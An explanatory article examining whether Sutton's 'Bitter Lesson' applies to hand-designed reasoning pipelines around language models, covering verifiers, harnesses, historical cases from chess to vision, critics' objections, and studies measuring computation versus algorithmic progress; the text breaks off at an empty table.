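# The Bitter Lesson and Hand-Designed Reasoning Pipelines

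## Language models, computation and reasoning pipelines

The bitter lesson is the thesis that, in artificial intelligence, general methods that can use more and more computation eventually outperform systems with human knowledge built in. The computer scientist Richard Sutton named it in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Since then, engineers have hand-designed programs that break a problem into parts, send each part to a language model, check the outputs and assemble a result. These programs often raise a model's score, and researchers disagree about whether the bitter lesson applies to them.

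In this context, a general method is one, such as search or learning, that applies to many problems and improves with more computation. Built-in structure is any part of a system's approach to a problem that people design instead of letting the system learn or find it.

### Training computation and inference compute

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the function's parameters, usually billions of numbers, which are set during training.

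Language models use computation first in training and then in answering questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a pre-training stage that runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, followed by a post-training stage that refines the result. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. It grows with the number of tokens the model writes, so ten answers take about ten times as much as one. According to the report, earlier progress came largely from bigger models, more data and more pre-training, but since January 2025 it has come increasingly from post-training and extra inference compute. Scaling means increasing training computation, data, parameters or inference compute.

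A simple way to use more inference compute is to have the model write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so later steps can build on earlier ones.

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text roughly as people would have continued it. Reinforcement learning adds a different signal: the model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. When the score comes from an automatic check of correctness, the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, shows how this works in practice. To train its R1-Zero model, DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs for each question and rewarded each one for a correct final answer, with a second reward for putting the reasoning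 between prescribed tags. The training algorithm then compared each output's reward r with the rewards of its group:

advantage of output i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and we ignore the tags, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the four correct outputs more likely and the other twelve less likely. DeepSeek's researchers placed no constraint on the reasoning itself, because they suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. A reasoning model is a model that has learned to produce long chains of thought through reinforcement learning.

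### One problem in four arrangements

A small example is the problem of finding a formula for the sum of the first n squares, 1² + 2² + … + n², and showing that it holds for every n. *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026) proves in its first chapter that the sum is n(n+1)(2n+1)/6. Every current model can solve this without help, and the example is useful only because it is small enough to show who does which part of the work.

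In the simplest arrangement, a person types in the problem and the model answers once. The person designs only the wording of the request, and the model does the rest, including deciding to try small cases, guessing a formula, doing the algebra and deciding when to stop. Nothing outside the model checks whether the guess is right.

Best-of-N adds a verifier, which is a program or model that judges whether an answer or a reasoning step is correct. The surrounding code samples N answers to the same question and keeps the one that the verifier rates highest. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) counts unit tests and proof checkers among automatic verifiers, and mentions learned reward models for tasks that have no such check. An outcome reward model scores only the final answer, while a process reward model scores each step. For the sum of squares, a few lines of code can test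 each candidate formula by comparing its result with the actual sum for several values of n. The formula (5n² − 7n + 4)/2 gives the correct sums 1, 5 and 14 for n = 1, 2 and 3, but gives 28 for n = 4, where the sum is 30. A verifier that stopped at n = 3 would accept the formula. A person has designed the sampling loop and the test, but the model still supplies every candidate and all the reasoning that leads to it.

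Search means generating many possible solutions, or pieces of solutions, and using a score to decide which to keep or extend. Best-of-N is a basic form of search. More elaborate forms explore partial solutions and backtrack when a verifier's score drops.

The third arrangement uses decomposition: it splits the problem into smaller problems, solves them separately and combines the results. A person might lay down four stages, each with its own call to the model. One call works out the sum for small n. Another proposes a formula that fits those values. A third proves the formula for n = 0, and the last proves that if the formula holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. These two proofs together make up mathematical induction. As *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* points out, induction can prove a formula but cannot find one, so whoever designs the pipeline has to know that guessing needs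 a stage of its own. The last call must carry out this algebra:

n(n+1)(2n+1)/6 + (n+1)² = (n+1)(2n² + 7n + 6)/6 = (n+1)(n+2)(2n+3)/6

The right-hand side is the original formula with n + 1 in place of n, which completes the proof. The model supplied the guess and the algebra, but a person supplied the plan. The same plan works for sums of cubes. For most geometry problems it would be worse than having no plan, because it would use every call on an approach that fails.

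The code that runs these calls, called a harness, gives the model prompts, tools, memory and control flow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. Many papers call the harness a "scaffold". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some authors use "scaffold" only for what engineers assemble before the model runs, though this distinction tends to break down because the harness keeps rebuilding those parts during the run. A pipeline is a harness whose stages and their order were fixed in advance by people. An agent in which the model's output determines the next step has a harness but no pipeline in this sense.

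The last arrangement ends in a proof assistant, Lean. The Lean community's *Lean and its Mathematical Library* defines a proof assistant as software that provides a language for defining objects, stating their properties and proving those properties, and that checks the proofs down to their logical foundation. In this pipeline, one stage formalises the statement, which means translating it from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. The next stage prompts the model for a proof in Lean and runs it. If Lean reports an error, the harness sends the message back and the model tries again. A pass is reliable because, according to Lean's reference manual, a minimal kernel checks every proof in its most basic form, including proofs produced by Lean's automation, so a bug in the automation cannot make a false theorem pass. The proof covers every n, while the numerical test covered only a handful.

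People designed Lean, the translation stage and the retry loop, and the model writes the proof. Either a person or the model may write the formal statement, and errors can still enter at that step. For example, "Find a formula for the sum" could be translated into Lean as "there is a function f such that f(n) equals the sum for every n". A one-line proof could just let f be the sum itself. Lean would accept that proof, even though it doesn't provide the formula the problem asked for.

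### Subject knowledge, procedures and tests of success

People contribute three different things to these arrangements, and arguments about the bitter lesson go wrong when they run them together.

Designers can build three kinds of things into a reasoning system. The first is knowledge of the subject. For example, a mathematician knows that the sum of the first n squares is a cubic polynomial in n. A program given that fact can find the formula by fitting a cubic to the four values 0, 1, 5 and 14, with no language model at all. It will be fast and correct, but useless for nearly every other problem. The second is a procedure for solving problems, such as "try small cases, guess, then prove by induction". This applies to more problems than a fact about sums does, but it still reflects somebody's opinion about how to do mathematics. The third is a test of success, such as comparing the answer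 with the true sum or checking the proof in Lean. The system can use a test to detect when it has succeeded, but the test doesn't specify how to find the solution.

The dispute is mainly about knowledge and procedure. General learning methods need a test of success as much as hand-built systems do, since reinforcement learning requires a score. Sutton has never disputed this, and *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) argues that an AI system can build up and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. In a talk reported in *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (The Decoder, 2026), Sutton made much the same point about discovery, which he said requires generating variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. The evaluation can come from people or from a clear goal, such as a formally valid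 proof. Because general methods also use verifiers, such as DeepSeek's reward for correct answers, a verifier is not necessarily evidence against the bitter lesson.

The distinction between a test and a procedure is sometimes unclear. A process reward model trained on people's judgements of individual steps encodes some of their views about how a solution should proceed. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes another borderline case, in which a model with 104 billion parameters needed a hand-designed reward to develop structured formatting and self-verification. Because it rewards a way of working, it belongs with procedures even though it is a score. The paper reports that the reward was redundant at one trillion parameters, where the behaviour appeared without it. Two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, but comparing the need for the same reward at different scales is the right way to look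 for one.

### The exact question

The advantage of a pipeline P is the score a model m gets on a set of tasks with P, minus the score it gets on the same tasks without P's stages. In both cases, m has the same amount of inference compute c and access to the same test of success. Without the stages, m might write one long chain of thought or make repeated attempts.

advantage(P, m, c) = score with P − score without P

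This number, at one value of m and one of c, shows whether a pipeline helps a given model today. Testing the bitter lesson requires knowing whether the advantage persists as m and c grow. A large advantage today is weak evidence that it will persist, because "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) itself grants that built-in knowledge helps in the short term.

A harness can give a model of fixed size something that training on the harness's transcripts does not. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters in a harness that arranges calls in a tree, where some calls propose solutions independently and others merge them. With 85 calls per problem, the system solved 43.6% of a set of competition problems. When they trained the same model on transcripts of those runs to carry out the whole procedure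 in a single pass, its accuracy levelled off near 36%. They also proved, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that a model of fixed depth with a short chain of thought cannot always tell whether a path connects two points in a directed network, even though a harness that queries it only about individual links can. The gap in accuracy closed when the trained model had 4 billion parameters, but that result compares a larger model without the harness to a smaller model with it. The question here is whether the harness would still help the larger model, which requires a separate comparison.

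Unequal spending can also distort the comparison. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a harness in which one agent planned a software application, another built it and a third tested it. Given a one-sentence request for a video-game maker, the harness produced a playable game and a single agent produced an unplayable one, but the harness run cost more than 20 times as much. The design and the extra spending may each explain some of the difference, and one pair of runs is not enough to separate their effects.

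Even when computation is controlled for, the advantage of a hand-designed pipeline may not rise or fall steadily as models get stronger. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared complex and lightweight harnesses on 300 software-engineering tasks. With Qwen models, the gain from the complex harness shrank as the models became stronger. With DeepSeek models, the gain did not fall smoothly. The paper suggests a threshold effect, in which very weak models cannot make use of a complex harness and very strong ones can solve many of the tasks without it. If so, a comparison of only two model sizes could show the gain rising or falling, depending on which sizes were chosen.

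The apparent effect of model size also depends on the measure used. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five harnesses on models with between 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters. The spread across all five showed no clear trend with size, but the leading harness's advantage over one rival shrank from about 0.49 to under 0.08. The two scored 0.664 and 0.172 with the smallest model, and 0.968 and 0.893 with the largest. The shrinking lead seems to fit the bitter lesson, but a harness that scores 0.968 has almost no room left to show an advantage.

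Whether a pipeline becomes obsolete therefore depends partly on the tasks it is used for. When an engineer at Anthropic moved to a newer Claude model, they could remove the stage that divided the work into short sprints. The separate tester became unnecessary for work that the new model did reliably alone, but it still caught real faults in work at the edge of the model's ability. A pipeline can thus stop helping on the tasks that people built it for and still help on harder tasks that nobody had thought of attempting before. Somebody who always works on the hardest feasible problems may never see the pipeline become obsolete, even though somebody who tracks a fixed benchmark will.

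## Sutton's argument of 2019, its historical cases and the first objections

A single comparison between a pipeline and a bare model cannot show whether the pipeline's advantage will last. Sutton's reasons for expecting such advantages to fade come from the history of AI. In the essay of 13 March 2019, which has no equations and no measurements, Sutton drew on four cases. The argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

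1. Computation becomes exponentially cheaper, so researchers soon have far more of it than they had when they started a project.
2. Knowledge that researchers build into a system helps in the short term, but its benefit eventually levels off, and it can even hold back further progress.
3. Built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that leave it less able to use extra computation.
4. Researchers have limited time and become attached to their approach, so work on built-in knowledge displaces work on general methods.

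Conclusion: general methods that use computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin.

Sutton's premise that computation keeps getting cheaper generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He thought that most researchers worked as if their computation were fixed, in which case using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. A researcher could therefore make a sensible choice for one project and still contribute to a mistake by the whole field.

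Sutton conceded that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other". He thought they conflict in practice because time is limited and because building in knowledge complicates the methods. The concession matters for pipelines built on language models because the time that hand-designed structure takes varies so much. A team might spend three years building knowledge of pawn structure into a chess program, while one person can write a four-stage prompt in an afternoon and delete it in a minute. When the structure takes so little time, most of the case against it has to rest on the claim that it makes extra computation less useful.

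Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. A program can always examine more possibilities or train on more examples. The essay ends with a stronger claim, which one can reject while accepting the rest. Sutton held that the contents of minds are so complex that people should stop looking for simple ways to build knowledge of space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries into a system. They should build in only methods that let the system discover such things.

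### When a general system overtakes a structured one

Suppose a structured system scores 40 + 5x on some test and a general one scores 20 + 10x, where x is the base-10 logarithm of the computation each uses. The structured system starts 20 points ahead but gains only half as much from each tenfold increase in computation. The scores are equal at x = 4, where both systems use 10,000 units of computation and score 60.

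Now suppose the structure adds its 20 points without lowering the slope. The structured system then scores 40 + 10x, and the two lines never meet.

| Computation | x | General system (20 + 10x) | Structure that lowers the slope (40 + 5x) | Structure that keeps the slope (40 + 10x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 2 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 80 | 70 | 100 |

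Cheaper computation is therefore not enough for the conclusion. The argument depends on structure lowering the slope.

The benefit of structure can be measured by how much more computation the general system needs to match the structured system's score. In the last column, it always needs 100 times as much, which is two more units of x. In the column where structure lowers the slope, it needs 100 times as much at x = 0, 10 times as much at x = 2 and the same amount at x = 4. At x = 6, the structured system scores 70, which the general system reaches with a tenth of the computation.

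How long the lead lasts depends on how fast computation grows. Moving from x = 2 to x = 4 requires a hundredfold increase, which would take about 13 years at one doubling every two years. It would take less than three years at the fivefold annual growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for training the most compute-intensive models.

Structure can lower the slope by ruling out good solutions. A reader commenting on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's early reply to Sutton described the trick as encoding knowledge that constrains incorrect solutions but not correct ones, and added that it is not at all obvious how to do that. Structure can also use up computation. If a chess program takes twice as long to evaluate each position because it applies more expert rules, it can examine only half as many positions in the same time.

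A milder possibility is that the lead shrinks to nothing but never reverses. *Bias is the Absence of Data* (Yan, 2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that most methods that stop helping at scale are "extra training data in disguise". A system with enough real data would learn the same thing anyway. Such structure becomes redundant but not harmful, so removing it is less urgent.

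### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Chess is Sutton's first example, and the record is more mixed than his essay suggests. A chess program searches by trying each legal move, each reply to it, and so on to some depth. It usually cannot search to the end of the game, so an evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops. The program then chooses the move that guarantees it the best score. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched on custom chips. It evaluated roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak, according to Michael Nielsen's notes on Sutton's essay.

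Deep Blue's evaluation function also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Nielsen reports that it had roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost. One feature applied to a rook on the same file as a pawn of its own color. If the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, the program credited the rook with about half the value of being on an open file. Three of Deep Blue's builders wrote that this feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

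So Deep Blue was a hybrid. Its victory is good evidence against some researchers' hope that understanding chess would make massive search unnecessary, but poor evidence that search without expert knowledge would have won in 1997. Evidence that a program could succeed without such knowledge came about twenty years later, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no hand-designed features. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers. If he is right, 1997 was to the left of the point where the lines cross.

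In Go, early programmers used human knowledge to avoid search, because the number of possible continuations is so large. DeepMind's first AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that learned partly from human experts' games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started from the rules, learned only from games against itself, and beat the earlier versions. This is the cleanest of the cases, because the same organisation removed a source of human knowledge from its own system and got a stronger one. But it is not a controlled experiment, since DeepMind changed the network's design at the same time. AlphaGo Zero also kept a tree search and the rules of Go, which determine exactly who has won each game. Few problems have a test of success that is so reliable and easy to apply.

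For speech recognition, Sutton goes back to a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states, such as parts of speech sounds, each of which produces a short stretch of audio. If s₁, s₂, … are the states and x₁, x₂, … the stretches of audio, the model multiplies two probabilities at every step:

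P(states and audio) = product over t of P(sₜ given sₜ₋₁) × P(xₜ given sₜ)

A program estimates these probabilities from recordings, then looks for the sequence of states that best explains a new recording. The statistical systems won, and statistical methods gradually became dominant in language processing.

Hidden Markov models also make strong assumptions. They treat each state as depending only on the one before it, and each stretch of audio as depending only on the current state, which is not true of real speech. Deep learning later dropped assumptions like these and did much better, so hidden Markov models, which had beaten systems with more built-in knowledge, lost to systems with less. Sutton gives no error rates or amounts of computation for either change. The case therefore shows the order in which the methods replaced each other, but the effect of computation is harder to separate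 from that of the growth in recorded speech.

Computer vision went through a similar sequence. Researchers first designed the features themselves, such as edges or SIFT, which describes a small patch of an image so that a program can recognise it at another size or angle. Convolutional networks learn their features from examples, but people still decide how the network processes the image. It applies the same small filter at every position, so a detector that it learns in one corner works everywhere. A filter of 3 × 3 pixels uses the same nine weights at every position, while connecting every pixel of a 224 × 224 image separately to every position in an output of the same size would take about 2.5 billion weights.

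Vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020, gave up most of this structure. They cut an image into patches and let the network learn which patches should influence which others. On small datasets they did worse than convolutional networks, because they had to learn from examples what is built into convolution. According to Nottingham in *The Bitter Lesson six years on*, they reached the state of the art once their training set exceeded 300 million images.

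This is an instance of the crossing lines, with data as well as computation on the horizontal axis. In 2019 Sutton described convolution and certain invariances as the only structure that modern vision systems still used, and argued in the same essay that people should not build in symmetries. This success came a year later, so it supports his argument better than one he could have picked from the past.

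### Human design in the winning systems

Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, replied within a week that people had put their ingenuity into the winning systems too, only in different places. The main example was convolution, which people designed to handle objects appearing anywhere in the frame. Brooks thought that making a network learn this would take many orders of magnitude more resources. Vision transformers answer part of the objection, because developers trained them without convolution even though this required very large training sets.

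The same objection is harder to answer when it concerns data. Brooks described a self-driving network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this error, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different light. A network could learn this from enough labelled images, but Brooks considered that collecting and labelling them would build in knowledge just as much as adding a stage for colour. Sutton himself has since criticised language models for relying on human text.

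Later experiments give an idea of how much this hidden work contributes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small language models on combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They measured how much less computation a newer design or collection needed to match an older one on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest training budget, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

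That partly supports Brooks. The 2019 collection contained web pages that had received enough votes on Reddit, a fairly direct form of human judgement. Newer collections use trained classifiers to predict which text will improve a model, so learning has taken over part of the selection. Patel and Han also suspect, but did not test, that careful filtering matters less for large models because they have the capacity to learn from worse text. If they are right, data curation is a kind of structure whose value falls with scale.

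Brooks also attacked the premise that computation would keep getting cheaper. Some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year towards twenty. Training had become too expensive for individuals and even for large university departments. A self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for its computers, while a human brain runs on 20 watts.

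The available computation kept growing anyway, but mostly for reasons other than Moore's law. The amount used to train language models rose about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate cited in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Doubling every two years would have given a factor of only about 23 over that period. Specialised chips, more chips per training run, longer runs and much larger budgets accounted for the rest. This doesn't undermine Sutton's conclusion, which requires only that researchers have more computation. But part of the growth now depends on investors' willingness to pay, which is less dependable than a trend in manufacturing.

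Brooks argued that solutions should be compared by their total cost, including human work and energy. Someone running a small robot on a battery cannot rely on a general method that needs a thousand times the power to win. The robot may still benefit indirectly from large-scale training through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher" model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed about 3% of the teacher's training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train the teacher, which has to be trained first.

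### Problems with little data

The machine-learning researcher Max Welling objected that computation cannot replace missing data. In his reply, which Clark (2019) quotes in the newsletter Import AI, he appealed to the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is error from wrong assumptions, which more data does not remove. Variance is error from fitting chance patterns in a limited sample. Human assumptions reduce variance because they leave less to learn, but they can add bias.

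Linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs, makes the trade-off easy to calculate. With p parameters to estimate from n examples and a noise variance of 1, the average error is about

bias² + p/n

apart from the noise that no method can predict. Suppose that a structured model has 2 parameters and a squared bias of 0.04, while a general model has 50 parameters and no bias. With 100 examples, the structured model's error is 0.06 and the general one's is 0.5. They are equal at n = 1,200, where 0.04 + 2/n = 50/n. With 10,000 examples the errors are about 0.04 and 0.005, and the general model is far ahead.

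If the assumptions are exactly right, the bias is zero and the structured model's error is 2/n, against 50/n for the other model, so the structured model is better at every n. This fits what some physicists and machine-learning researchers report. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that ordinary deep learning is nearly hopeless for some problems in lattice field theory, which simulates particle physics on a grid, but that it works when people build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

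These symmetries are exact, unlike the assumptions used in vision. It is only roughly true that an object's position in a photograph doesn't matter, or that neighbouring pixels matter most, so with enough data a network without these assumptions can do better than one that has them built in. Sutton's advice against building in symmetries seems too broad when a mathematical law guarantees them.

Welling's example was self-driving cars, for which he recommended stronger assumptions, such as an understanding of physics. One reply is that computation can sometimes produce data. AlphaGo Zero could generate its own training games because the rules of Go provided a perfect simulator. An approximate simulator relies on its designers' knowledge of the world, and a system trained in it can learn their mistakes. The objection is therefore strongest for problems with little recorded data and no reliable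 way to simulate or check an outcome.

### The meaning of "ultimately" and "general"

Nielsen accepts that AlphaZero supports Sutton, but complains that Sutton's word "ultimately" gives no guidance because it could mean five years or a hundred. In the meantime, the best system may well be a hybrid, as Deep Blue was in 1997.

This is a fair complaint against the essay as practical advice. The advice would be more useful with measurements of both systems at several levels of computation. These can be used to estimate where the two lines cross, and a forecast of available computation turns that estimate into a date. Without such measurements, "ultimately" is compatible with almost any result, since a defender can always say that the lines have not crossed yet.

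Nielsen adds that Sutton chose examples from only part of computing. Nobody produces a pocket calculator or an operating system by training a neural network to behave like one. Algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more than faster hardware to progress in factoring whole numbers. Ho and colleagues collect similar findings from elsewhere in computer science. One experiment tested SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as old solvers running on 2019 hardware.

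A defender of Sutton can reply that many of these algorithms are general methods. A better SAT solver improves search on any problem that can be written as a logical formula, and it uses extra computation well. The essay doesn't discourage improving search. The calculator is a better counterexample, because people know the exact rules of arithmetic completely, so a learned approximation adds nothing. But a learning system could write the calculator's code, so it still matters whether the claim is about the finished program or its designer.

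Nielsen also suspects that the lesson's defenders exclude calculators by defining AI as the problems for which hand-written solutions fail. A related objection is that people decide which methods count as general after seeing which ones won. Deep Blue counts as a victory for general methods despite its thousands of chess features. Sutton recalls that the losing side in computer chess said brute-force search was not a general strategy. Convolution was among the winning methods in 2019 but looked like a hand-made bias a year later.

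The charge has less force if "general" is used to compare two rival systems. Before they compete, one can ask which would need fewer changes to work on a different problem and which would improve more with ten times the computation. Hidden Markov models can then be more general than rules about the vocal tract and less general than deep networks. Vision transformers also pass this test, since transformers already worked on text before anyone applied them to images at scale. Deep Blue remains a difficult case because it beat its rivals by using more computation, without being more general. Its chips and features were useless for anything except chess.

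### How much progress came from computation

If Sutton is right, computation should account for much of the recent progress in language models, and the human contributions that last should be those that make computation more useful. Several groups have tried to measure how much of the progress came from computation and how much from human contributions.

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. The measure was loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

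L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The researchers then replaced N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with the year of publication. A model from 2020 would have a larger effective size than one from 2015 with the same N and D, and the fitted growth rate measures the improvement in algorithms.

They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If this trend is extended from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much computation. Actual computation grew by a factor of about a million. In a second analysis, they averaged each factor's contribution over the possible orders of adding the factors, and attributed 60–95% of the gains to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

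Computation comes out ahead, which favours Sutton, but human invention still contributed a substantial factor of 22,000. More importantly, "algorithms" here covers every improvement other than more parameters or more tokens, including better data and the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. This is different from built-in structure in Sutton's sense, since the transformer, for example, contains no facts about grammar. Even if algorithms had contributed 90%, the bitter lesson could still be true, provided that the algorithms were general.

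The number is also uncertain. Algorithms and computation improved together, so their effects are hard to separate, and Ho and colleagues never directly observed a 10,000-fold gain. In a 2026 post for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Anson Ho discussed Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 analysis assumed all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", though he still thinks a severalfold improvement each year is likely.

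A historical average like this also assumes that an improvement is worth the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed components from a small modern transformer and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the individual changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together by less than 10. Multiplying the separate factors, including the switch from an older kind of network, predicted a total of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9 because the gains overlapped.

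They then trained models of different sizes to compare how quickly each design improved with scale. A transformer with the main improvements made since 2017 and one without them improved at nearly the same rate, so those improvements give a roughly constant advantage. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs, an earlier design that reads text one token at a time and carries a limited memory forward, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

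Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to the computation of 2023, where they estimated a total gain of 3,360 since the LSTM:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 computation |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Better division of computation between parameters and data | 3.7× |
| Improvements worth the same at every scale | 2.6× |

The factors multiply, apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose value grows with computation make up 88% of the total.

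This result supports a version of the bitter lesson in which human ideas matter greatly. Improving LSTMs through scale alone would have taken a great deal of computation, and people had to invent the transformer. But the invention removed a restriction by letting each token draw directly on any earlier one, and the benefit grew with scale. Patel and Han similarly see much of model research as making it possible to use larger amounts of computation.

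The study contains no example of structure that helps small models and hurts large ones. This is unsurprising, because the researchers tested techniques that the field had kept, and a technique that failed at scale was unlikely to be among them. Developers do encounter such techniques. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

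The largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the computation of 2023 was several orders of magnitude beyond anything the researchers ran, so small changes in a slope greatly change the extrapolated total. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the same work for a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. The broad conclusion is more robust than the total, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total when they varied the difference in slopes by 25%.

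The same sequence of models can also show rapid algorithmic progress or none, depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers, all with an added technique that doubles their efficiency at every scale. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency of the series appears to grow by 63% a year, because larger models benefit more from the transformer's steeper scaling slope. Compared with ordinary transformers, it doesn't grow at all. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from applying one old idea at increasing scale.

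Whether computation or ingenuity seems more important also depends on whether one looks at the best models or the cheapest adequate ones. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. For the top model, scaling explained 77% of performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end, while training computation rose almost 5,000-fold. Algorithmic improvements shared by all developers were worth a factor of 7.5.

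However, better methods cut the computation that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15%, after a correction for guessing, by a factor of 50. Sutton's essay describes the top of the field well, but a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed task has more reason to listen to Brooks and Nielsen.

These studies mostly measure computation in pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues included innovations only up to 2023 and left out reinforcement learning and harnesses, which they thought might also have effects that depend on scale. The same comparison of slopes would work for a hand-designed pipeline.

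## Verifiers, decomposition and search around early language models, 2021 to 2024

Engineers built structure around early language models because the models made too many small mistakes to finish long calculations correctly. If each step is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a chain of ten steps is entirely right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a chain of twenty about 36%. To get all ten steps right 90% of the time, a model needs about 99% accuracy on each step.

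This calculation assumes that a single mistake ruins the answer, which was nearly true at the time. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues explained in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) that the models had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution rarely recovered after a mistake. Without a better model, people could still sample many chains and pick one, make each step easier, or check a partial solution before extending it.

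### Trained verifiers and majority votes

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI collected 8,500 grade-school word problems, called GSM8K, that each take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 models, training them further on 7,500 of the problems with written solutions. Larger models scored higher, but the improvement was so slow that the trend suggested a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to score 80%, about 57,000 times as many as the 175 billion in the largest GPT-3.

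Their alternative was a trained verifier, which they built and used in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, for only two passes over the training problems, because further training makes its samples too similar to each other.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train a second model on these labels to predict the probability that a solution is right.
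4. For each test problem, sample 100 solutions and return the one with the highest predicted probability.

With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly beat the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, which gave one answer per problem. Cobbe and colleagues equated the gain with a 30-fold increase in model size. But the smaller system used more inference compute. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so generating 100 solutions with the small model takes about 3.4 times as much compute as generating one with the large model, and scoring them roughly doubles that.

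Training the verifier required only problems with known answers. Nobody had to describe what a good solution looks like, so the verifier was a learned test of success rather than built-in knowledge of arithmetic. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifiers often relied on coarse heuristics.

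The 10¹⁶ extrapolation did not hold up because it assumed fixed training data. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported that training on synthetic problems with solutions written by GPT-3.5 raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 44.6% to 68.2%. Adding a verifier then raised it to 81.5%, a smaller gain than the one from the synthetic data.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, did without a trained verifier. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, sampled 40 chains of thought and returned the most common final answer. These are their results on GSM8K:

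| Model | Parameters | One answer | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
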